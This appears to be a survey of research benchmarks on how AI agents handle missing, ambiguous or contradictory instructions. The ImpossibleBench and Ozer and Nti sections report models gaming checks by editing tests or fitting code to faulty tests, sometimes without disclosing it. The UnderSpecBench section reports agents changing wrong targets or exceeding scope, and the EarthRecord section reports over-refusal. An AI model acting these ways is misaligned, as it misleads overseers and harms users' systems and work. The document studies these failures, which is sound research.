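Averaged over the ambiguous and missing versions, unclear goals cut completion by 57.2 points. Unclear constraints cut completion by only 2.1 points but compliance by 73.0 points. With the constraints missing, agents scored slightly higher on completion than with complete instructions, but every agent that finished had broken a rule, which a benchmark that measured only completion would not detect. Unclear context mostly made agents waste effort. They used about 67,000 more tokens (the word fragments that models process) per run, probably because they were searching for and comparing possible sources.

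The low completion rates for missing goals partly result from the design. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so a run that ended with a sensible question counted as incomplete. Huang and colleagues looked more closely at one pairing, GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness. In 112 of 141 runs with a missing goal, the agent followed the rules but didn't finish. It had asked a question in 55 of those 112 runs.

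### Is it fair to score an agent on a rule it never saw?

No agent succeeded in any of the 2,880 runs with missing constraints, but an agent can't be expected to obey a rule that nobody told it. This objection is even stronger in the meeting example, where the request omits the ban on restricted material and also encourages the agent to use validation material. The tool list no longer warns about credentials either, so an agent that opens the packet is following its instructions. Other tasks may be worded more neutrally, but Huang and colleagues' guidelines for writing these versions allow this kind of encouragement.

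The 4.7% compliance rate is therefore better evidence of what happens when a user forgets to state a rule than of carelessness in agents. The result matters to the user whoever is at fault. Huang and colleagues conclude from it that people with little time to write instructions should state the limits first.

The ambiguous version tests judgement somewhat better, because the agent still knows that secret material is off limits. But an agent may not learn that the packet contains credentials until it opens the packet. A fairer grader would also consider what the agent did next, such as whether it reported the mistake.

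The objection is weaker when an experiment leaves out goals or context, because an agent can often tell that something is missing. For example, a user might name a file without saying what to do with it.

### Estimating what a question is worth

Because the agents got no replies, Huang and colleagues estimated how much replies would have helped. For each run, let C be 1 if the agent asked a question and 0 if it didn't, and let J be 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it didn't. F is the share of runs in which the same model and harness succeeded on the complete version of the task. The estimate replaces J with F whenever the agent asked:

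J_clar = (1 − C)J + CF.

The average gain is then

g = E[J_clar − J] = E[C(F − J)],

where E is the average over runs.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an agent attempts a task ten times with the goal missing, and F is 0.8. It asks a question in four attempts. Three of the four fail, and one succeeds anyway because the agent goes on to guess correctly. The gain is

g = [3 × (0.8 − 0) + 1 × (0.8 − 1)] / 10 = 0.22,

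so the estimated success rate rises by 22 points. The other six attempts add nothing, even if they all failed and one question would have saved them.

The estimate is optimistic about the questions agents did ask. It assumes that the user supplies everything missing and that the agent then works as well as if it had known from the start. It also doesn't count any rule the agent broke before asking.

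Even so, the estimate reverses the order of the two kinds of unclear goal. Estimated success rises from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal is missing, but only from 25.0% to 31.6% when it is ambiguous. A missing goal does more harm if nobody answers the agent's questions, but agents notice it more often. For missing constraints, estimated success rises only to 3.2%, because agents so rarely asked.

How often an agent asks also depends on the harness. Across the six reduced versions, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of its runs in the NullClaw harness and 3.0% in the OpenClaw harness.

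### Rankings on complete and reduced tasks

Success on complete tasks was a poor guide to success on reduced ones. The table averages each model's results over the four harnesses.

| Model | Complete tasks | Reduced tasks | Reduced tasks, with estimated replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84% | 17% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 82% | 14% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 82% | 25% | 36% |
| GLM-5.3 | 69% | 24% | 32% |
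| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 20% | 30% |

Of the five models, the two from OpenAI have the two highest scores on complete tasks and the two lowest on reduced ones. They still rank last when the estimate gives them credit for their questions, so a penalty for asking doesn't fully explain the reversal. Caution may explain part of it, because an agent that neither asks nor guesses can't succeed, while one that guesses sometimes does what the user wanted.

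### Giving the agent someone to ask

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, gave agents a tool for putting questions to a simulated user. Their tasks come from three benchmarks: TheAgentCompany (office work in a simulated company), SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) and MCP-Atlas (work with a range of software tools). A language model divided each instruction into segments and labelled them as goal, constraint, input or context. It also rated how critical each segment was and how easily an agent could guess it, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The priority for removal was

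criticality × (1 − guessability).

A file name that is essential (1) but half guessable (0.5) gets a priority of 0.5. For the final set, the researchers deleted one or two segments from each instruction.

They then ran agents on every reduced task to see whether the deletion mattered. They labelled a gap "outcome-critical" if the agents always failed, "divergent" if results varied from run to run, and "benign" if the agents reliably worked out the missing part. They also discarded any deletion that had created a different but valid task. For example, "find all users between 18 and 34" can become "find all users", and an agent that then lists everyone has completed that task correctly. This filter deals with part of the fairness objection. The final set has 285 reduced tasks.

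The simulated user is a language model that has access to the deleted text. It answers questions about that text and responds to anything else by telling the agent to use its best judgement. The table shows the share of MCP-Atlas tasks that each model solved at least once in three attempts.

| Model | Complete | Reduced | Reduced, with questions | Points gained per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
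| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 0.15 |

The drop from the first column to the second depends heavily on how the researchers chose the tasks. They used only tasks whose complete versions three of the models could solve, and they chose half of the set to have outcome-critical gaps. The recovery in the third column is more informative. Every model gained at least 21 points when it could ask questions, but none returned to its original score.

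The last column measures efficiency. GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points, but GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many questions. On the software tasks, however, GPT-5.2 benefited from asking more often. It asked in 81% of attempts and raised its score from 69% to 91%, while Sonnet asked in 11% and stayed at 79%. Whether GPT-5.2 asks too many questions depends on how much the user minds being interrupted.

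Pu and colleagues tested this by adding a note about the user to Sonnet's instructions. When the note described a busy executive whom the agent should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure, Sonnet asked 124 questions over 300 runs, and its partial-credit score rose by 16.7 points. When the note described a user who was waiting to help, Sonnet asked 266 questions and gained 25.6 points. The 142 extra questions added 8.9 points. Sonnet asked less when the note implied that interruptions would bother the user more, which fits the first section's rule for when to ask.

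Vague wording can cause more harm than missing information. In tests with Gemini 3 Flash, replacing a detail with a phrase like "the file" often led agents to confidently choose a wrong interpretation, whereas deleting the detail sometimes made them notice the problem. Observed success rates in AM-BENCH are lower for missing information than for ambiguous information, which seems to contradict this, but agents there got no answers to their questions. With estimated answers, success rates are higher for missing goals than for ambiguous ones, consistent with Pu and colleagues' findings.

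### When the answer arrives

A question can also come too late. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) took 84 of these reduced tasks, disabled the tool for asking, and inserted the missing information as a user message after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the steps that the model usually needed for the complete task. The experiment had more than 6,000 runs, including comparison runs with the full instructions and with no clarification.

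The table shows the percentage of cases in which a model succeeded at least once in three attempts.

| Benchmark and missing item | Complete | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 57 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 33 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 83 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 46 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 83 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 63 |

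On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal early almost restored the original score, but most of the benefit was gone by the 30% point. Gulati and colleagues attribute this to how much of the work depends on the missing item. If an answer would be worth V points at the start, and a share d of the agent's actions so far depended on what it didn't know, the answer is now worth at most V × (1 − d). A wrong goal affects nearly every step, while a missing data source affects only the steps that use the data, and the agent may find the source by exploring.

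The study's abstract makes the stronger claim that clarification after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than none at all. But on SWE-Bench Pro, even the latest messages helped. The clearest support for the claim is for inputs on MCP-Atlas, where the score was 25% with a message at the 90% point and 33% without one. These four rows rest on only 18 to 28 task-model pairings, so an eight-point difference could easily be chance.

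Gulati and colleagues also recorded when models asked questions unprompted, in 100 sessions per model on tasks from TheAgentCompany. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The first question came 43% of the way through on average for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Sonnet. According to the MCP-Atlas results, that is too late to ask about a missing goal. On TheAgentCompany itself, the timing of goal information made no reliable difference, because agents seldom succeeded even with complete instructions. GPT-5.2 asked in more sessions than Sonnet but succeeded in fewer, 3% compared with 11%.

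On the same benchmark, Pu and colleagues had reported that GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of attempts, Sonnet in 79% and Gemini 3 Flash in 32%. The models rank in the same order in both studies, but the rates differ widely. The selection of tasks and the software around the models may explain the difference, so it is hard to interpret how often a model asks without knowing the setup.

### Acting on the wrong target

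Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, built UnderSpecBench from 69 task families in software and server administration, such as deleting old code branches, restarting a service or undoing a release. They based each family on a documented incident, a known vulnerability or the documented behavior of a tool. One incident is the software company GitLab's accidental deletion of a production database in 2017.

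Each family has 32 wordings, which vary the clarity of the action (four levels), the clarity of the target (four levels) and the potential damage (two levels). The families contain 2,208 prompts in total. The clearest wordings identify one object by its full name, while vaguer ones may refer to "the old one" when several objects fit. The system the agent works on stays the same.

The grader compares the system's state before and after the run. It checks whether the agent did what the user intended, whether it changed the wrong object, and whether it went beyond the necessary scope, for example by deleting a whole folder instead of one file. A run counts as a safe success only if the agent did the intended thing and made neither mistake.

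| Model and harness | Safe success | Wrong target or excess scope | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 in OpenCode | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% |
| Codex-5.1-mini in OpenCode | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in OpenCode | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| Codex-5.1-mini in Codex | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% |

The abstract gives a higher range for these mistakes, 55.8% to 67.8%, because it counts only the runs in which the agent acted. Asking a question counts here as neither a success nor a mistake, though it is probably the best response when several branches fit the description. The low success rates therefore don't mean that agents failed in all the other runs.

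DeepSeek V4 had more safe successes than any other model, and also more mistakes, because it acted in 83% of its runs and almost never asked. A ranking by successes alone would put it first. An administrator of a live database might well prefer Haiku, which succeeded less often but did less damage.

The clarity of the target mattered most. Among runs in which the agent acted, 67.9% were safe successes when the target was fully specified, compared with 8.6% when it was vaguest. The agent changed a wrong object in 75.1% of the runs in which it acted on the vaguest targets. The fairness objection is weaker here than in AM-BENCH because an agent that finds several matching objects can tell that it is guessing.

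Agents were about as likely to act when a mistake would have affected a shared or live system (64.0% of runs) as when it would have stayed contained (65.5%). Haiku in Claude Code asked slightly more often when the stakes were higher (47.1% against 42.0%). A careful agent should ask much more often in that case, so these agents seem to have given the stakes too little weight. But the prompts signalled the stakes only through their wording, and comparing only two levels is crude. The models were also mostly small, and Ji and colleagues ran them without the confirmation prompts that many users leave on.

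### Finding the gap and revising an answer

To handle a gap well, an agent has to notice it, identify the fact that would fill it, and make use of the answer. The second step is the subject of Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*. One of their examples is: Janet had some eggs and ate one, so how many does she have now? If x₀ is the number she had, x₁ the number she ate and y the number left, then

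y = x₀ − x₁, with x₁ = 1.

The model can't work out y from what it is given. It has to choose a question from a list, and only the question about x₀ helps, because x₁ is already known. Every problem in the benchmark can be solved with one additional fact, so the grader can check the choice exactly.

The best models of early 2025, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, chose correctly more than 80% of the time on school mathematics but only 40% to 50% of the time on logic and planning puzzles. Those scores are still well above chance, since the planning puzzles offer 46 options on average and someone picking at random would need 18.5 tries to find a useful question. Models often couldn't identify the right question to ask even when they could solve the complete version of the same problem. Li and colleagues thus found that solving a problem and recognizing what information is missing are partly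 separate abilities, and ordinary reasoning benchmarks test only the first. Newer models would probably score higher. As with the BBQ item about the gym, the list of options gives the model a hint that something may be missing.

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) tested whether models make good use of information that comes late. It split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. In an example from GSM8K, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he is playing against his sister, that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and finally that two melt every 15 minutes.

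After the fourth message, a model might answer three hours (60 / 20). The fifth message introduces melting at a rate of eight snowballs an hour, so Jay gains only 12 an hour and the right answer is 60 / 12 = 5 hours. A model that keeps its first answer, or adjusts it instead of solving the problem again, may never reach the right one.

Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance was about 90% when models got the whole instruction at once and 65% when they got it in pieces. Performance dropped even when the instruction was split across only two messages. The models' best attempts got only slightly worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts grew a lot. Laban and Hayashi attribute this to early assumptions and premature answers that the models then relied on too heavily. The simulated user kept supplying pieces whether or not the model asked for them, so the experiment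 measures how well models revise their work rather than how readily they ask for missing information. The models tested date from early 2025 or before.

Models show a similar weakness on professional tasks. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests them on 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and the tasks take an experienced professional seven hours on average. Expert graders rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than a professional's in 47.6% of cases. But the prompts supplied the full context, and the researchers acknowledge that people at work often have to find out for themselves what a task involves. When the researchers gave less context in the prompts, performance fell. GDPval is not interactive, so this experiment tests how well models guess the missing context and doesn't show how much asking a few questions would have helped.

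### Simulated users and real ones

If simulated users answer more fully than real people, the experiments with replies will overstate how much asking helps.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 451 people with 31 language models playing the customer in 165 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, keeping the agent the same. The simulated customers were more cooperative than the people, gave complete information at the start, and showed less real uncertainty. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly instead of objecting. On a 0-to-100 index of similarity to human users, the best model scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

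The effect on agents' success rates depended on the simulator. Zhou, Sun and colleagues sorted the tasks into five bands of difficulty, took the absolute difference between the success rates with simulated and human customers in each band, and averaged these differences, weighting each band by its number of tasks. The average difference was 9.6 points for GPT-4o and 17.2 for GPT-5.1. Two groups of people differed by 8.1 points on the same measure, so GPT-4o's figure is only slightly larger than ordinary human variation. The largest difference among the main results, 22.0 points, was for a model specially trained to sound human. Absolute differences don't show direction, but the researchers report that agents generally succeeded more often with simulated customers than with people.

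Real customers may differ from simulated ones even more than the participants did. The participants were paid volunteers whose written instructions gave them the details of each case. A real customer may not know their order number or understand the agent's question.

The objection therefore applies to the gains of 21 to 32 points that Pu and colleagues found on MCP-Atlas, since their simulated user always had the deleted text. It applies even more to the estimates in AM-BENCH, which assume a perfect reply. Laban and Hayashi, by contrast, think their experiment understates how much performance models lose in real conversations, because their simulated user always ends up supplying everything. The wrong targets in UnderSpecBench and the rarity of questions about constraints in AM-BENCH don't depend on a simulated user, because they concern what agents do before anyone replies.

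## Tests with contradictory instructions and questions that have no answer

In the removal experiments by Huang and colleagues, among others, an agent could still reach a right outcome with a good guess or question. Other tests include requests that no response can satisfy as written, because the question has no answer or the instructions contradict each other. A model should then report the problem, decline, or do whatever part is possible, and the grader has to recognize these responses.

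### Mathematics problems with a missing premise

James runs 3 sprints of 60 metres, 3 times a week, so he covers 540 metres a week. If the problem leaves out the length of a sprint, the total could be anything. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, define such problems exactly. Let P be the set of premises, Q the question and F(P, Q) the set of answers that follow logically. Removing a premise Pᵢ creates a missing-premise problem if

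|F(P, Q)| = 1 but |F(P \ {Pᵢ}, Q)| ≠ 1.

Removing James's name would not count, because the answer doesn't depend on it.

Fan and colleagues removed a number from each of 582 GSM8K problems and a premise from each of 58 competition problems from MATH. GPT-4o graded the responses. A response counted as an abstention only if it identified the missing premise and either declined to answer or asked for more information.

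| Model | Type | Abstained, GSM8K | Abstained, MATH | Average tokens, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Ordinary | 44.0% | 15.4% | 219 |
| s1.1-32B | Reasoning | 16.0% | 15.4% | 5,024 |
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 46.9% | 15.4% | 202 |
| OpenAI o1 | Reasoning | 55.7% | 30.8% | 838 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Reasoning | 16.5% | 3.8% | 3,246 |

The first two rows are the cleanest comparison, because s1.1 is the Qwen model with extra training in reasoning. Its responses were 23 times as long, and it abstained far less often on the school problems but exactly as often on the competition problems. o1 did better than GPT-4o on both sets, so Fan and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning models lack critical thinking fits some of these models much better than others.

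The models that failed had often noticed the problem. Fan and colleagues found that reasoning models could identify the missing premise early and still keep rereading the question and guessing what the user meant. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally recognize whether a problem is solvable but don't abstain when it isn't.

### AbstentionBench

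*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of test beyond mathematics, to 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions. In one example, a vet has prescribed 5 mg of a drug per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give the dog without mentioning the dog's weight. Other questions rest on a false premise, have no agreed answer, depend on personal opinion or leave the user's intention unclear. Some are "stale" questions about events after the model's training. A model that can search the web might answer these correctly, so the right response depends on whether the harness provides search.

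The scoring rule is broader than Fan and colleagues' because it counts as an abstention any response that avoids a direct answer, including one that expresses uncertainty or answers only part of the question. "It depends on her weight, but a 20 kg dog would need 100 mg" would probably count as an abstention here. It might not count under Fan and colleagues' rule, because it neither declines to answer nor asks for the weight.

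A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judges whether each response is an abstention. It agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample. The judge's prompt, which *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reprints, includes the correct label for the question. That label shows whether the tested model should have abstained, which could bias the judge's classification of a hedged response.

The main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. A model that declined every question would get 100%, so the benchmark includes answerable questions too. That doesn't fully solve the problem. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) uses a sample of 8,220 AbstentionBench questions, of which 44.7% are unanswerable. On that sample, a model that always declined would have a precision of 44.7% (the share of its abstentions that were right), and the usual combination of precision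 and recall would be

F1 = 2 × 0.447 × 1 / (0.447 + 1) ≈ 62%.

Such a model would be useless, even though 62% looks respectable. Kirichenko and colleagues found generally high precision in the models they tested, so indiscriminate refusal doesn't explain their results.

Recall ranged from almost zero on one set of medical questions to nearly perfect on a set of questions whose answers nobody knows. Larger Llama models abstained about as well as smaller ones. Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models, s1.1 and a version of DeepSeek R1, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and they abstained less in mathematics and science too. Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens made its answers more accurate but did not improve abstention, and made it worse on one dataset. Results for o1 were mixed.

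This loss may not be inherent to reasoning. A system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model) that described when to abstain raised recall in both kinds of model without much loss of precision. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that training also improved abstention.

### Newer models and the opposite mistake

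Many models from 2026 abstain readily, some too often. *EarthRecord* (2026) tests agents on questions about satellite images. Twelve of the questions cannot be answered from the available evidence, and each model tried every question three times. The table compares each model's 36 runs on the unanswerable questions with its 219 runs on questions that require recognizing something in the images.

| Model | Abstained when evidence was insufficient | Abstained on recognition questions |
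|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 36 of 36 | 38.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 36 of 36 | 42.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35 of 36 | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 35 of 36 | 4.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 of 36 | 0.0% |

Astra is slightly ahead of Opus in the first column, but it declined 25 recognition questions on all three attempts, and Opus answered 12 of those correctly every time. Before abstaining, Astra typically made only two tool calls and usually didn't look at an image.

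Declining to answer and asking for clarification also seem to be different skills. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) describes an entry in a competition on answering questions from supplied documents. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.79 on unanswerable questions, about the same as on answerable ones, 0.61 on questions that the documents answered only in part, and only 0.34 on underspecified questions, where it should have asked for clarification. A benchmark that tested only unanswerable questions would not have shown the weakness on underspecified ones.

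### Conflicts within a prompt

*ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts contradictions into otherwise ordinary requests. One prompt asks for an email of exactly five sentences and later requires at least ten. The researchers started with 100 detailed instructions, had GPT-4o write conflicting additions, and corrected these by hand. This gave them 864 instructions with one conflict each.

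In the first test, models had to say whether an instruction contained a conflict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an average F1 of 87.3% and GPT-4o 84.9%. Gemini 1.5 Flash had 67.1%, hardly better than the roughly 66% a model would get by always answering "yes".

Then they gave models the instructions as normal requests and sorted the responses into four classes:

- The model writes the email without mentioning the conflict.
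- It points out the conflict and asks what to do.
- It points out the conflict, chooses a solution and writes the email.
- It does something else, such as refusing for an unrelated reason.

In tests by He and colleagues, when an instruction had one or two conflicts, GPT-4o answered without mentioning them in 97.5% of cases. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the conflicts in 45% of cases, usually to ask for clarification, which the researchers consider the best response. Models were more likely to satisfy whichever of two conflicting constraints came later in the prompt.

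Telling models to look for conflicts helped, but it also led to unnecessary questions. With such a prompt, GPT-4o asked for clarification on 96% of instructions with a conflict, up from 1%, but also on 40% of those without one. EarthRecord shows the same trade-off, and a test can detect this only if it includes requests without conflicts.

He and colleagues removed vague conflicts, such as a request for 150–200 words that should also be "brief". This makes grading more reliable, but conflicts in ordinary requests are probably often vague.

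### Conflicts between the developer and the user

When a system prompt conflicts with a user's message, the developer's instruction normally has priority. If a shop's system prompt forbids naming competitors and a customer asks for a competitor's name, the model should follow the shop's rule. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) has 499 such conflicts in 20 families, and control prompts without conflicts.

*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) scores models on this benchmark and an older one, IHEval, by dividing their performance on conflicts by their performance on controls. The ratio separates difficulty prioritizing instructions from general difficulty following them, but it can rank a weaker model above a stronger one. A model that passes 45% of conflicts and 50% of controls scores 90%, while one that passes 76% and 95% scores 80%.

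When the system prompt and the user give conflicting instructions, models differ widely in which they follow. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on 41 such conflicts over wording, format and style, where a program can check which instruction a model followed. Some models favoured the system prompt and others favoured the user. For a third group, the source of the instruction made no difference.

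Language models used as graders can also get the priority wrong. In *IF-RewardBench* (2026), they had to choose the better of two responses, and they tended to prefer the one that obeyed the user when the user and the system prompt disagreed. On examples drawn from IHEval, most did significantly worse than random guessing. An evaluator who relied on such a judge would reward the wrong models.

### Software tests that contradict the specification

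*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the tests for coding tasks so that they contradict the written description of what the code should do, and code that follows the description must fail. For example, if a function should return 4 for the input 2, a "one-off" change makes the test expect 5. A "conflicting" change keeps the original test and adds a second one that expects 5.

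The tasks come from two standard benchmarks: 103 hard programming problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 repairs to real software from SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the changes to the tests. For the software repairs, the researchers checked that the original solution failed the new tests. The instructions gave the description priority over the tests, so the ideal score is 0%, and any pass means the model prioritized the tests.

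GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off software repairs but 2.9% of the one-off programming problems. On the conflicting repairs, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%, and o3 passed 49%. The models passed by fitting their code to the faulty tests or by altering the tests, which the instructions forbade.

The wording of the instructions had a large effect on pass rates for the programming problems. With looser instructions, GPT-5 and o3 each passed more than 85% of the conflicting versions. When they were told to stop and explain any faulty test, GPT-5 passed 1% and o3 passed 33%. The loosest wording asked the model to follow the description and also pass all the tests, so a model that passed had followed at least half of the request. But rates were also above 85% with a wording that didn't mention passing the tests, so the contradiction in the prompt can't fully explain the high rates.

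GPT-5 still passed 54% of the conflicting software repairs under strict instructions. Giving models the option to flag the task for a human and stop working cut GPT-5's rate to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Opus 4.1.

A score of 0% doesn't prove that a model handled the contradiction well, because a model that can't write working code would also get 0%. Zhong and colleagues therefore also report each model's results on the original tasks. Even when a capable model fails the altered tests, the score doesn't show whether the model reported that they were faulty.

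In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) recorded both behaviours in newer models. They wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. They asked each model for code that followed the specification, but added that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. Each model did 120 runs.

| Model | Broke the specification or edited the tests | Clearly explained the conflict in those runs |
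|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 23 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 |

The two Claude models reported the faulty test in 238 of their 240 runs. Kimi and Qwen broke the rules equally often, but Kimi was much more open about it.

In another 280 runs, Ozer and Nti told the models to prioritise the specification, leave the faulty test failing and explain why. No model broke the specification, and the models reported the conflict in 279 runs. All seven could evidently handle the conflict once they knew which instruction mattered more. Their behaviour without that guidance still matters, because a user who hasn't noticed a contradiction can't say how to resolve it. The tasks were also very simple, so the instruction may not have such a clear effect in large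 software projects.

Developers now run similar tests. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports reward hacking rates of 37.5% on impossible coding problems and 20.0% when the prompt warned against shortcuts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra never went beyond its authorized target in a test with difficult or impossible tasks, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, exceeded its target 48% of the time. Astra's result doesn't show how often it told the user that a task was impossible.

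### One item, two graders

One of Ozer and Nti's tasks is to write a function that recognizes palindromes, which read the same in both directions. Under the specification, the function should ignore capitalization and punctuation, so "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama" is a palindrome. However, one test requires the function to reject it.

Suppose a coding task has five tests, one of which contradicts the specification. Model A follows the specification, passes the other four tests and explains why the fifth is wrong. Model B writes code that passes all five and reports only that the tests pass. A grader that checks only the test results would score B higher, while one that requires the code to follow the specification and the report to identify the conflict would give credit only to A.

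| Model | Tests passed | Reported the conflict | Score for passing all tests | Score for reporting the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 5 | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| B | 5 of 5 | No | 1 | 0 |

The actual models differed almost this sharply. If a grader checked only whether the contradictory test passed, Gemini 3.6 Flash would score 100% and the two Claude models 0%. Requiring faithful code and a clear report instead would drop Gemini to 0% and raise the Claude models to 99%.

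A few such items can also reverse a close ranking on a larger benchmark. Let q be the share of items with a contradiction. Suppose B solves a share d more of the ordinary items than A, A always reports contradictions, and B never does. If the grader credits reports, A comes out ahead when

q > (1 − q) × d, or q > d / (1 + d).

If B leads by four percentage points (d = 0.04), the threshold is about 3.8%, so four contradictory items in a hundred are enough to put B behind. If the grader ignores reports of contradictions, B stays ahead no matter how many contradictory items there are.

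Kimi often broke the specification and then reported doing so, which puts its runs between the two cases. Ozer and Nti recommend measuring compliance and disclosure separately. With a single score, Kimi would have to be graded like either the Claude models or Gemini, or given an arbitrary amount of partial credit.

### Telling the user that a task can't be done

Sometimes an agent discovers only partway through its work that a request is impossible. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) contains 516 tasks set in a simulation of nine everyday apps, such as email and online shopping. In one infeasible task, a simulated user asks the agent to forward a message to an address that doesn't exist. The agent should say so, get the correct address from the user and send the message there. Other tasks are ambiguous or require the user's approval, and 210 tasks combine two or three of these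 difficulties.

The grader compares the apps' data before and after the run to verify that the agent made the right changes and no others. It also checks that the agent raised every issue it needed to. Each task comes with a list of the relevant questions and answers, and the simulated user marks which of them the agent's messages cover. Unnecessary questions don't lower the score.

Claude Opus 4.7, run as an agent that acts by writing code, scored highest, with 61.8% on infeasible tasks, 35.7% on combined tasks and 48.6% overall. In a harness that had it call one function at a time, it scored only 25.5% on infeasible tasks, so the score reflects much more than a tendency to report problems.

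When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 all the information it would otherwise have had to ask for, its success rate rose from 41.8% to 78.1%. When the simulated user refused to answer, it fell to 12.8%. Some agents never noticed that a request was impossible, while others noticed but made up the missing information. Even a good answer didn't always help, because agents sometimes acted on it but forgot an earlier requirement.

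Every infeasible task in AppWorld-UL has an alternative that the simulated user will accept, such as a corrected address. The benchmark therefore tests whether an agent can report an obstacle and work around it, but not whether it will stop when the task can't be completed.

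## Evidence from real work and everyday use

Researchers built all the tests described so far to score models. In a real job, somebody wants the result, and much of what the worker needs to know is in old files, colleagues' heads or unwritten habits. Zhu found that benchmarks imitating paid work rank models much as exams do, but the analysis compared benchmarks only with one another. To learn whether scores predict useful work, researchers have to give models real assignments or study what happens when customers do.

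### Epoch AI tries to automate itself

In February 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho had the best available agents attempt some of his regular tasks, and they failed all of them (Epoch AI, *How close is AI to taking my job*). Epoch then turned the idea into a larger test. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round, which had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each of six models got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get, and had one attempt at each task with no human help.

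Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Epoch graded AI models' work by hand, using the criteria it applies to its own staff. A score of 100% means Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. Hong and colleagues warn against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, because the criteria that models meet may be the easy ones. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of this work if an employee had submitted it.

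In the next round, in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) again tested six models, and again none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. Two Claude models did reach the level of an outside contractor in analysing a data centre.

An average of 82% is possible with no finished tasks because the standard requires everything to be right. If a task had 20 criteria and a model had an independent 0.85 probability of meeting each one, it would meet all 20 only 0.85²⁰ ≈ 4% of the time. Epoch also drops tasks that models have mastered, so the finding that no model met the standard on any task covers only the tasks that remain. Before the October results, for example, it removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates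 that step.

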